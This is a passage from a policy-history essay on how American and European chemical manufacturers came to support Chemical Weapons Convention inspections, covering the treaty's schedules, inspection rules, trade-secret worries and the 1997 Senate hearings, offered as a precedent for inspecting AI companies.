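# The chemical industry's support for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether AI companies would do the same

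## The treaty and its inspections of commercial plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. Governments concluded the treaty in 1992, and it has been in force since April 1997. More than 190 states belong to it, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a page by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The treaty lets international inspectors enter commercial chemical plants, including plants whose owners have never made a weapon. The main American and European manufacturers' associations supported these inspections, although they feared losing trade secrets. Governments now face the question of whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would let inspectors in on similar terms, and the chemical industry's choice is the closest precedent.

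### From the Geneva talks to 1997

Germany brought chlorine gas to the battlefield in 1915, and the two sides in the First World War used 17 toxic agents over the next three years. Governments responded with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them, and the major powers did both. In the early 1970s a forum in Geneva affiliated with the United Nations, later called the Conference on Disarmament, began work on a ban that would also cover production and stockpiles. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes two decades of very slow talks among some 40 countries. The end of the Cold War then made agreement easier, and Iraq's gas attacks on Iran in the 1980s and Saddam Hussein's threats in the 1991 Gulf War made it more urgent.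 Negotiators finished the treaty in September 1992, and governments began signing it in Paris in January 1993.

The treaty could not take effect until six months after the 65th country ratified it. The Office of Technology Assessment expected it to take effect in early 1995, more than two years before it did. The United States ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, and it took effect later that month.

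When the treaty took effect, it also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs the inspectors. The treaty binds only governments, so each member has to pass a law that requires its own firms to file reports and admit inspectors. Each member also sets up a national office to collect the reports and deal with the OPCW.

Two trade associations matter most on the industry side. One is the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), now the American Chemistry Council, which had backed a ban on chemical weapons since 1978. In 1993 its 180 member companies owned more than 90 percent of US chemical production capacity. The other is CEFIC, the European federation of national chemical associations, now called the European Chemical Industry Council. Both belonged to an industry group that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

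### Why the ban reaches civilian factories

Thiodiglycol is a sulfur-containing solvent used in ballpoint pen ink and other ordinary products. It can also be converted in one reaction step into mustard agent, the blistering poison of the First World War, which injures the skin, eyes and lungs. Chemists therefore call it a precursor of mustard agent, and because it has both commercial and weapons uses, they also call it a dual-use chemical. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, nearly all the chemicals that go into chemical weapons have legitimate commercial uses, in pesticides, medicines, plastics or paints.

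Banning such substances outright would have shut down legitimate businesses, so the drafters tied the ban to purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates, explains that any chemical someone intends for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears on one of the treaty's lists. A factory may therefore keep thiodiglycol to make ink, but not to supply an arms program. Satellite images cannot reveal that purpose, so a government that wants to know whether a neighbor is keeping the ban has to find out how much thiodiglycol the neighbor's factories made and where it went.

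Nuclear weapons require a large, costly and specialized industrial base, which makes them easier to police than chemical weapons. A state can make chemical agents with commercial equipment sold almost everywhere. Earlier arms treaties had hardly touched private business in the United States. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, opened just two American aerospace plants to Soviet inspectors. In 1993, the country had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, with about a third of the world's production capacity. A treaty that relied on inspecting factories had to involve this industry and needed a way to decide which plants deserved the most attention.

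### The schedules and the quantities that count

The negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the danger they pose and how much commerce depends on them. Schedule 1 holds the warfare agents and their last-stage precursors, which have little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with low to moderate commercial use. The OPCW's consolidated treaty text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists thiodiglycol among the precursors in this schedule. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in very large volumes. Some of these, such as phosgene, were used as weapons in the First World War and are now everyday industrial materials.

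A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities," covers plants that make organic (carbon-based) chemicals not on any of the lists. According to UK government guidance (2016), these plants are included because their equipment is versatile enough to make other chemicals. The rules are stricter for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the usual building blocks of chemical agents. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, such as oil refineries, are exempt.

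Each category has two thresholds. Above the lower one, a company must declare its plant every year; above the higher one, inspectors may come.

| Category | Examples | Declaration above (per year) | Inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, laboratories | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard, ricin | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, BZ | The hallucinogen BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | The pesticide Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
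| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other facilities, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Unlisted organic chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other facilities, remainder | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures come from *Verification Annex Part VII* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and the figures in the rows below come from the same site's *Verification Annex Part VIII* and *Verification Annex Part IX*. The Schedule 1 row follows the Office of Technology Assessment's text, but its summary table lists the inspection threshold as 10 kg. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for medicine, research and developing defenses.

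An ink company that uses four tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must declare it but is not subject to routine inspection. If it uses twelve tonnes, it can be inspected, and it remains open to inspection for some time after cutting back, because the rule covers use in each of the previous three years as well as expected use in the next. The company has these duties because Schedule 2 covers firms that process or consume a chemical as well as those that make it, whereas Schedule 3 covers only makers. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore expected the treaty to affect carmakers, electronics firms and paper mills. It roughly estimated that the United States had 200 to 300 plants above the Schedule 2 declaration threshold, about 1,000 under Schedule 3 and at least 10,000 making unlisted organic chemicals.

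Declarations are also more detailed where the danger is greater. For a Schedule 2 site, a company reports exact tonnages, production capacity and the purpose of each chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it reports output only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A maker of unlisted chemicals does not have to name them.

### Routine and challenge inspections

A routine inspection implies no suspicion. The OPCW inspects a plant because its declared activity is above the threshold. On their first visit to a Schedule 2 site, inspectors assess the risk by looking at the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored and how easily someone could convert the equipment. The OPCW then decides how often to return. The host government and the OPCW also conclude a facility agreement, which sets out what inspectors may see, sample and read at that site, unless both consider it unnecessary.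 The government gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit, which lasts no more than 96 hours.

Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities have a lighter regime. Software picks sites at random, with weights for geographical spread and for what the OPCW knows about each plant. Inspectors must give at least 120 hours' notice and finish within 24 hours, and there is no facility agreement unless the host government asks for one. The treaty limits the number of these visits to any one country each year to three plus 5 percent of the sites it has declared in the two categories, or to 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight visits, and one with 340 can receive the maximum of 20. The United States had more than 10,000 plants to declare, so it was certain to have a limit of 20, and any particular American plant had a very small chance of being picked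 in a given year.

A challenge inspection begins when one member state suspects another of cheating and asks the OPCW to inspect a particular place, which can be a declared plant, an undeclared warehouse or a military base. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, can stop the request within 12 hours if it judges it frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Otherwise, the inspection follows the timetable in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex Part X*. The accused government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides may then argue for up to 72 hours over where the boundary runs, while the inspectors log and film the vehicles that leave. The government must give the inspectors access within 108 hours of their landing.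 For a plant already declared under one of the schedules, the journey to the perimeter may take no more than 24 hours and the briefing before entry no more than three.

Access in a challenge inspection is "managed": the site may cover or withhold sensitive things if it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not breaking the treaty. In 1993 American companies expected such inspections to be rare. A challenge amounts to a public charge against another government, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought it unlikely that anyone would use one on a factory that the OPCW could already visit routinely. An ordinary chemical company was therefore mainly concerned with what would happen during a routine visit.

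### What inspectors do in a plant

The Office of Technology Assessment expected a typical inspection team to have six to ten people, including a chemical engineer, a process engineer, an analytical chemist and interpreters. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors have to confirm that the plant is making no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches its declaration, and that nothing has been diverted to weapons. They use three methods, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

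Inspectors begin by looking at the equipment. They may follow the process from where raw materials arrive, along the feed lines and around the outside of the reaction vessels, to storage and waste treatment. A line built for warfare agents would probably have corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment that an engineer would notice. But a government that cared little for its workers' safety could use standard equipment and replace it as it corroded, so a plant with ordinary equipment may still be making warfare agents.

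Inspectors therefore take samples, or have plant staff take them under supervision, from the production line, the waste stream, or the walls and floor. Sensitive instruments can detect traces of an agent or its breakdown products long after a production run. This method can also fail if the operators have decontaminated the line thoroughly enough. The team may then want to send a sample to an outside laboratory, but at Schedule 3 and other sites it needs the host government's consent to do so.

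Auditing records can expose cheating that checks of equipment and samples would miss. A thiodiglycol plant could make exactly what it declared, with no trace of mustard agent on site, and still sell part of its output to a weapons program. Inspectors can use production logs, stock figures and shipping papers to check whether the quantities add up. At Schedule 2 sites, the treaty entitles them to these records "as appropriate". Elsewhere, they see records only if the host government agrees that it would help.

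### Confidential business information

All three activities can also expose confidential business information, which a company most wants to hide from its competitors. It includes trade secrets, such as a formula, a catalyst or the exact temperature and pressure at one step of a process, and commercial data, such as costs, suppliers, customer lists and marketing plans. The basic recipes for most bulk chemicals have been in print for decades. A manufacturer makes its profit on small improvements in yield, purity or cost, and a rival who learned of them could copy them without paying for the research.

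Chemical companies often preferred to keep their know-how secret rather than patent it, and the Office of Technology Assessment found several reasons why. A patent gives an inventor a monopoly for a fixed term, 17 years in the United States at the time, in exchange for publishing the invention. Much of the companies' know-how consists of refinements to known processes, which are not novel enough to patent. Publication can also help a rival design a similar product that the patent doesn't quite cover. And some American firms regarded a published patent as "a license to steal," because many countries either had no law against copying or did not enforce the one they had.

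Inspections worried these companies so much because a trade secret is worth money only while competitors do not know it. A patented process is already public, so its owner loses nothing when an inspector sees it. The law does not protect the owner of a trade secret from a rival who discovers the same thing independently. The owner can sue a thief but has to prove the theft, and often the first sign of it is a cheaper copy on the market.

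Industry analysts had identified several ways an inspection could expose trade secrets. Labels on containers might identify a supplier or the purity of a raw material, and a control panel might show the conditions of a reaction. Residue from a valve could reveal a different product that the company had made on the same line. The inspectors would come from many countries, some of them home to competitors, and would not be subject to American law. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the risk serious, especially for small specialty firms that depend on a single process. But chemical companies were already losing secrets to their own employees, to electronic eavesdropping and to competitors who flew over plants under construction, and the Office thought that treaty inspections might add only marginally to the threat.

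## American manufacturers, 1978 to 1997

In the 1920s, American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to reject the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas. Some of them had made chemical weapons during the First World War. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the campaign succeeded, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

The industry stayed close to the military for decades. Karen Winzoski's *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (2011) covers the relationship from the 1960s to the 1990s. HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, a summary of her article, describes a lobby of military officers and industry executives funded by chemical companies. The lobby and the Army Chemical Corps pressed for more research on chemical and biological warfare. Pentagon spending on this research rose from $35 million a year in 1959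 to $158 million in 1964. In 1962 the Pentagon signed contracts with ten manufacturers to develop defoliants for Vietnam, such as Agent Orange.

Dow Chemical made napalm during the Vietnam War, and its recruiters faced hundreds of student demonstrations on American campuses in 1966 and 1967. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that public anger over napalm and Agent Orange had convinced manufacturers that military production could seriously damage their image. Mainstream companies began to avoid any association with chemical warfare.

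CMA publicly supported the Geneva talks in 1978. In October 1987 its board adopted a policy that committed the industry to work for the treaty. The association also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten major companies. Will Carpenter of Monsanto chaired the group, which met regularly with American officials to discuss unsettled points in the negotiations. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, CMA and foreign associations publicly pledged to work for a global ban.

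### The reasons of 1978

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for CMA's decision. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no military sales. CMA wanted to help write the treaty rather than wait for diplomats to present it with a bad one. It also expected public goodwill if it supported a ban and serious harm to the industry's image if it opposed one.

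Without military sales, companies had no weapons business to defend, but they could still have opposed inspections to protect their trade secrets. Their wish to shape the rules better explains their support, but only if they expected a treaty, and in 1978 the Geneva talks were still 14 years from finishing. An association could also have sent experts to Geneva without endorsing the result. Publicly opposing a ban on poison gas would have been much harder. As late as 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment expected chemical producers to avoid publicly opposing ratification because a ban was so popular. It thought they would defend their interests in the details of the American law implementing the treaty.

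CMA gained influence by taking part. Carpenter said that the industry's experts had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed. The industry's support was conditional. Brad Roberts, an arms control analyst whom the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, wrote that the industry thought the treaty would do it no undue harm, but only if the inspection procedures were "carefully developed and scrupulously honored."

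### Agent Orange, Love Canal and Bhopal

Winzoski argues that the whole reversal came mainly from the industry's desire to repair its public image, which Agent Orange and other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s had ruined. She draws on the argument, from American studies of regulation, that an industry will support rules that seem costly if they help restore its reputation and so raise its long-run profits.

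Agent Orange hurt the manufacturers' finances as well as their reputations. Making 2,4,5-T, one of its two herbicides, also produced a highly toxic dioxin. Studies for the Pentagon could not conclusively establish that dioxin had caused veterans' illnesses or birth defects in their children. Seven manufacturers nevertheless agreed in 1984 to pay $180 million to veterans and their survivors, and Monsanto's share was 46 percent. The companies then sued the federal government to recover part of the cost, and lost. HuffPost UK reports Winzoski's view that this experience left the industry wary of any similar request from the government. The legal costs alone could have made a company wary, even if it cared little about its image.

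Love Canal and Bhopal were industrial disasters unconnected with weapons. Hooker Chemical, later a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum, buried 19,000 cubic yards of toxic waste at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, between 1942 and 1952. Developers then built houses and a school there, and in the 1970s residents reported unusual numbers of birth defects and cancers. In Bhopal, India, a tank at a Union Carbide plant overheated in December 1984 and released methyl isocyanate gas that killed thousands of people.

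The dates only partly support the argument. CMA endorsed a ban six years before Bhopal and the Agent Orange settlement, so neither can explain that decision, though the Vietnam-era protests can. The events of 1984 better explain why CMA turned its general support into a board policy in 1987 and assigned senior executives to the work. The industry's leading advocate for the treaty came from Monsanto, which had paid the largest share of the settlement.

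The argument is harder to square with how the same companies responded to regulation of their ordinary products. Amy M. Hay recounts that Dow and other manufacturers fought throughout the 1970s to keep regulation favorable to industry. Dow defended 2,4,5-T, the herbicide that had contained the dioxin, for almost the whole decade. In 1979, a year after CMA endorsed a chemical weapons ban, Dow published an excerpt from a speech that attacked the new activists in Washington as "coercive utopians." Concern for its image did not make Dow give up a product it wanted to sell. Reputation probably swayed the industry on chemical weapons because a ban threatened so little of its revenue.

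### The refusals of 1990

The best evidence that companies wanted to keep away from chemical weapons comes from their dealings with the US Army. In the 1980s the Army was replacing its aging stockpile with "binary" shells. Each held two less toxic chemicals in separate canisters, which ruptured on firing, letting the chemicals mix in flight to form the nerve agent sarin. In December 1981 the Army invited manufacturers to bid to produce the ingredients. It also asked large firms whether they would make a component of another nerve agent, VX. According to HuffPost UK, every large company it approached refused. The Army then set out to make the ingredients itself at Pine Bluff, Arkansas.

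The Army still needed thionyl chloride, which ordinary manufacturers use in pesticides and plastics and which the treaty later put on Schedule 3. The Army's stocks from the 1950s ran out in January 1990. Only two American firms made the chemical in the quantity it wanted, 160,000 pounds: Occidental Chemical of Dallas and Mobay of Pittsburgh, a subsidiary of the German company Bayer. Both refused to sell, telling the Pentagon that company policy barred them from supplying chemicals for weapons, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990). A Mobay spokesman, Gerd Wilcke, told TIME that it was "not ethical" to take part in things that could end up in chemical weapons.

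The Pentagon considered using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government compel sales for national security, but never did. Winzoski's explanation, as given in HuffPost UK, is that officials realized the companies would use a court battle to tell Americans that the Army, not the industry, was responsible for the weapons. Some weeks after the refusals, President George H. W. Bush offered to stop production, and on 1 June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop. Winzoski concludes that the industry had left the president no other choice.

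That conclusion goes too far, because the shell program would have missed its deadline even if both companies had agreed to sell thionyl chloride. *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes other delays. The company that made the canisters was behind schedule and could not clear its backlog by October 1990, the deadline Congress had set for releasing the year's $47 million. The new plant at Pine Bluff was due in October 1989, but completion had slipped to the end of August 1990. GAO did confirm that the Army could not use the plant without thionyl chloride.

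The refusals are better evidence of the companies' motives, although the two firms also had reasons of their own. Occidental Chemical's parent company had owned Hooker Chemical and inherited the Love Canal scandal. Prosecutors in Cologne were investigating Mobay's parent, Bayer, over the sale to Iran of equipment that could help to make chemical weapons, according to Newsweek's *Defense* (1990). The US government had also spent more than a year accusing West Germany of letting its companies supply Libya and Iran, and it had pressed a German and an Indian firm to abandon a sale of 257 tons of thionyl chloride to Iran. Newsweek suggested that Mobay might be eager to make the United States practice what it preached. Mobay may therefore have refused more because of a German scandal in 1989 than because of Agent Orange.

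Turning the Army down also cost the companies little. According to HuffPost UK, the government's last offer for the binary program was $124.5 million, some of which would have gone to state-run plants, and the industry's sales in 1989 were $295 billion. The whole offer was about 0.04 percent of that year's sales. The treaty placed a much greater burden on the companies, requiring them to file reports and admit foreign inspectors to plants full of trade secrets. A firm might well give up a small contract to protect its name and still fight inspections, so the refusals alone do not show why the industry accepted inspections.

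### Experience with regulation

Large chemical companies may have supported inspections partly because they were used to them. By the 1990s they already reported to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and both agencies sent inspectors to their plants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association put the cost of environmental compliance at $4.9 billion in 1992. The direct cost of hosting treaty inspectors was small by comparison. In 1997 the Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial plants a year, and opponents of the treaty estimated that one could cost a company as much as $500,000. Forty inspections at that price would have cost $20 million, or 0.4 percent of the 1992 environmental figure. Reporting would have added to this, but the Office of Technology Assessment expected it to increase the burden on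 larger firms only marginally.

Experience with American safety and environmental inspectors made the treaty bearable for large companies but gave them no reason to want it. It was also a poor guide to the risk they feared most, that inspectors would learn their manufacturing secrets. Wayne Spears, who owned a maker of plastic pipe fittings, explained the difference in a statement to the Senate in 1997. He wrote that American inspectors look at workers' safety and emissions and take no interest in sensitive manufacturing technology, while treaty inspectors would understand his methods. His company did not let even its machine suppliers into its plants.

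Chemical companies may also have supported the treaty partly out of conviction. Winzoski's earlier thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry on US chemical & biological weapons policy* (2007), relied partly on interviews with people from industry and government who helped make the policy. It credits the chemical industry with a "tremendous contribution" to the treaty's success and argues that companies involved in defense can pursue "more enlightened ends" than their own financial interest. Her later article puts more weight on reputation and long-run profit. These motives are hard to tell apart, because executives who sincerely opposed chemical weapons and executives who worried about their company's reputation would both have backed a ban.

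In January 1989 Carpenter, CMA's chief representative, told a scientific audience that companies making chemicals closely related to weapons had accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential." CMA's board had committed to the treaty 15 months earlier, and negotiators had still not settled how to protect trade secrets. The protections that CMA won later therefore cannot explain why it first supported the treaty, though they may explain why it continued to do so.

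### Trade with countries outside the treaty

By the spring of 1997, enough countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 29 April, with or without the United States. Member countries would have inspections either way, so American manufacturers now had to consider what would happen to their trade if their own country stayed out.

The treaty penalizes that trade. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. They could trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members only for the first three years, and only with certificates that the buyer would not use them for weapons. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members also require certificates, and the treaty allowed for stricter controls after five years. Senator Joseph Biden, the treaty's leading Democratic supporter on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out that American negotiators had insisted on these penalties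 under Presidents Reagan and Bush. The negotiators had meant to pressure countries that refused to join, and American companies now felt that pressure.

The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, opposed the treaty. At his hearing on 15 April 1997, CMA's president, Frederick Webber, called the treaty "the right thing to do" and submitted a letter from his board, which had met the day before. About 40 executives had signed the letter, including the heads of Dow, Monsanto's chemical business and Hercules, three of the seven defendants in the Agent Orange case, along with executives of Occidental and Bayer's American company.

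The letter described the treaty as an extension of existing American policy and said, incorrectly, that Congress had voted in 1985 to end the military's production of chemical weapons. According to GAO, Congress appropriated $224.2 million for binary artillery shells between 1986 and 1990. The ingredient that Occidental and Mobay refused to sell was for those shells.

CMA's estimate of the trade at risk was also unreliable. In 1996 it had said that staying out of the treaty would cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. Helms told the hearing that CMA had lowered its upper limit to $227 million in March 1997. Webber now gave a range of $500 million to $600 million and admitted it had been a mistake to describe the sum as exports, because it also included imports.

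Helms then asked about Amiton, a pesticide on Schedule 2. He said that American exports of Amiton made up more than half of CMA's new figure and went almost entirely to countries that had not ratified the treaty. Webber had no numbers and promised an analysis, but the printed record contains only a note that the information was unavailable. If Helms was right, his point was more damaging than he made it sound, because those sales were at risk only if the United States joined the treaty. After three years, American companies could no longer have sold Amiton to those countries unless they had joined too.

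Even at face value, the estimate was small for an industry that exported more than $60 billion a year. Webber called it "the tip of the iceberg." He was more worried that trading partners would put up other barriers against a country that stayed outside the treaty, and he cited Germany, which had announced new restrictions on trade with non-members starting on 29 April. Helms doubted that Europeans would punish their own subsidiaries, since a little under 30 percent of CMA's members had foreign owners. Webber replied that American companies were very competitive abroad and that Germany's announcement was a serious signal. William Reinsch, who was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, backed him, saying that allies in the treaty would have to impose controls that would hurt American industry.

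CMA lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly to protect export markets. It had already endorsed a ban in 1978, before Reagan took office and his negotiators asked for trade penalties. The trade rules gave American companies a strong financial reason to keep supporting the ban, but they cannot explain why CMA endorsed it in the first place.

### The objections of smaller firms

Helms denied that CMA spoke for American business. He said it had 191 member companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who argued that large companies cope easily with regulation and that the burden keeps smaller competitors out of the market. The publisher Steve Forbes made the same argument. Kevin Kearns of the United States Business and Industrial Council, which represented more than 1,000 mostly family-owned companies,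 said a key reason large firms favored the treaty was that they had more resources than small ones. Opponents also warned of industrial espionage, compliance costs and unconstitutional searches by foreign inspectors.

The two sides disputed how many companies the treaty would affect, and each chose figures that suited its case. The Clinton administration estimated that about 2,000 plant sites would have to file declarations, more than 90 percent of them for unlisted organic chemicals. Biden broke down the remainder as 11 facilities under Schedule 1, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected several times as many four years earlier. Exemptions may explain part of the gap. The administration left out makers of plastics and synthetic fibers, for instance, but Biden acknowledged that the treaty's members had not yet approved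 some of the exemptions behind its count and would take them up on 6 May.

The opponents' examples were often weaker than their general argument. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil company, wrote that compliance could cost it $500,000 a year at its three refineries, and it listed chlorine, ammonia and sulfuric acid among the chemicals it would have to report. None of these is on the treaty's lists, and refineries were exempt. The company admitted in the same letter that it did not thoroughly understand the treaty. Spears said he had delayed an expansion that would create 200 to 300 jobs because he was uncertain about the treaty. Biden answered that Spears's pipe company would face no inspections at all. He was right about routine inspections, but the treaty allows challenge inspections at any site.

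Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, had a much better case against inspections. Dixie made none of the listed chemicals, and Johnson did not mind filing a declaration, but he worried that an inspector would learn how Dixie made its products. Large producers make bulk chemicals such as ethylene in plants dedicated to one product. They can buy or license the technology, so they compete on plant size, location and the cost of raw materials. Dixie made small batches of specialty chemicals using methods it had developed itself, which nobody could buy. An inspector who watched one of its reactors could note the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and the know-how "would be gone forever."

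Johnson's account suggests that the companies with the most influence in CMA risked less than some companies outside it. Biden told Johnson that his concern was legitimate. Reinsch promised that the Commerce Department would work with Dixie before any visit to keep inspectors away from its secrets. He added that plants like Dixie's would face no inspections for at least three years.

The firms did not divide neatly by size, however. Webber said that a third of CMA's members had annual sales of less than $100 million. Two executives at Sterling Chemicals took opposing positions. Virgil Waggoner, the vice chairman, signed CMA's letter in favor of the treaty. The next day Robert Roten, the chief executive, wrote to Helms that giving a foreign team "almost unlimited access" to the company's processes was unacceptable.

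Large companies probably did not support the treaty in order to hurt small competitors. Webber testified that only about 200 facilities would face both reports and routine inspections, and that most of them belonged to CMA members. The companies that supported the treaty were therefore accepting the heaviest duties themselves. Industry representatives had also helped design the form for unlisted chemicals, which was three pages long and required mainly an address and a range of output. Kearns objected that gathering the information might take hundreds of hours, and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that reporting would burden small firms more in proportion to their size. Large companies could accept that imbalance even if they had not sought it.

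The silence of most businesses did not mean they consented. Kathleen Bailey, a weapons analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the committee that many companies had never heard of the treaty or thought it applied only to chemical manufacturers. She had warned a biotechnology firm near San Francisco that it could face a challenge inspection. Its lawyer replied that nobody would want to inspect a company that did not make chemicals.

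### Export controls and the vote

Webber complained to the committee that Forbes had spoken of "blood money" and that other opponents had suggested CMA wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to hostile states. The industry did have a commercial interest in looser export controls. American companies needed licenses to export many dual-use chemicals, under controls that Washington coordinated with allied governments through the Australia Group. Carpenter had told the same committee that an effective treaty might lead governments to relax these controls. The Office of Technology Assessment had also predicted that freer trade among members would give the industry "a strong incentive" to support the treaty, although it expected the change to take several years.

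Helms pressed Webber on H.R. 361, a bill that would have eased export controls among the treaty's members. Webber admitted that CMA had joined a coalition that wrote in support of it. He denied that the association wanted to end controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, and said it hoped for a single system under the treaty once countries had learned to trust it. CMA clearly hoped to gain from easier trade, but wanting fewer license applications for sales to treaty members is very different from wanting to arm Libya or Iran.

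The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Four weeks later, Biden answered Johnson's question from the hearing about whether other governments could increase the limit of 20 routine inspections a year for plants that made Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. Biden wrote that they could in theory, but that American officials thought it highly unlikely and would strongly oppose it.

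## European manufacturers and the joint industry proposals of 1989 to 1991

West German chemical companies had dealt with arms inspectors long before any manufacturers' association endorsed a treaty, while American manufacturers had dealt only with safety and environmental inspectors. When West Germany's allies agreed in 1954 to let it rearm, it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Inspectors from the Western European Union, a defense alliance of seven countries, visited West German chemical plants to check that the country was keeping its promise.

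Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, began holding workshops on chemical weapons in 1974. The workshops included tours of chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands and East Germany in the 1980s, according to Trapp (2012) in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Diplomats and company experts could also discuss problems there that were not yet ready for formal negotiation.

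These visits showed that a chemical company could let arms inspectors in and carry on with its business. They were weaker evidence that its trade secrets would be safe under the convention. The Western European Union's inspectors answered to seven allied governments, and the Pugwash scientists were guests, whereas OPCW teams would have a legal right to enter and would include people from competing and even hostile countries.

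### Imhausen-Chemie and the Rabta plant

In January 1989 the US government publicly accused West German companies of helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The main company involved was Imhausen-Chemie. Zanders and Remacle (1991), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, a volume of conference papers, call Rabta probably the best documented case of the spread of chemical weapons. The US had first raised the matter privately, but went public out of frustration with German inaction, days before 149 governments met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol.

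The West German government had some reason to be cautious. For more than five years its intelligence service had believed that Libya had a chemical weapons plant at another site, Abu Kammash, and that German firms had equipped it. The service withdrew that assessment in October 1988, after a long period of doubt. In Zanders and Remacle's volume, Zanders speculates that the mistake may have made the government slower to act on Rabta. Companies could also plead uncertainty, and many of those that had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons program insisted that they had had no reason to suspect anything illegal.

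Governments responded by tightening export rules. The West German cabinet made its first proposals in February 1989, and the European Community issued export regulations the same month. The German bill did not reach its final draft until May 1990, and critics accused the governing parties of delaying it on purpose.

Export controls place the burden on the seller, who needs a license and may come under suspicion even when the buyer is honest. A treaty with inspections offered exporters some relief, because inspectors could check what the buyer was doing. Bob Hawke (1989), then Australia's prime minister, made this argument to chemical executives that September in *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*. He said that without a treaty, legitimate business was much more likely to come under suspicion and honest traders were more likely to face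 discrimination. He also said that a treaty with credible inspections would let companies make and sell chemicals freely for any civil purpose.

That argument must have mattered especially to German exporters in 1989. But Europe's manufacturers had declared their support for a treaty more than a year before the Rabta affair, so the scandal can only have strengthened an existing commitment.

### What the European associations said

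CEFIC issued its statement on 7 December 1987, eight weeks after CMA's board committed itself to the treaty. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the talks written for a United Nations research institute, describes the views of CEFIC and the Japanese association as similar to CMA's. Most of the associations advised negotiators on how to protect confidential information, conduct inspections and report data, and on the organization that would employ the inspectors. Bernauer thinks the industry became interested in the negotiations late because a treaty had seemed remote until 1986 or 1987, when the talks suddenly sped up.

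In 1987 CMA, the leading American industry association, backed the treaty and asked for protection of trade secrets, but it opposed any expansion of the checks then planned for civilian plants. It also said that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. Four years later it was asking for a much broader inspection system than the one it had supported in 1987.

The American and European associations differed more clearly in organization than in opinion. CMA represented companies in one country and dealt mainly with one government. CEFIC was a federation of national associations whose governments sent separate delegations to Geneva. Britain's Chemical Industries Association later took its own seat alongside CEFIC in the industry's Geneva forum, but the German association did not.

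The German and British associations made their firmest public commitments on exports. In September 1989 they and the associations of the United States, Italy, France, Switzerland and Japan said that they had set up, or were about to set up, arrangements to monitor their own industries. CMA said its program covered 175 companies, which would review their export procedures, keep records of sensitive sales and voluntarily report suspicious orders to the government.

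Self-monitoring was a natural response to the Imhausen scandal, and it could stop a careless company from selling to Libya. But it could not replace inspections, because it relied on the seller's honesty and could not show what a government was doing in its own factories.

### The Canberra conference

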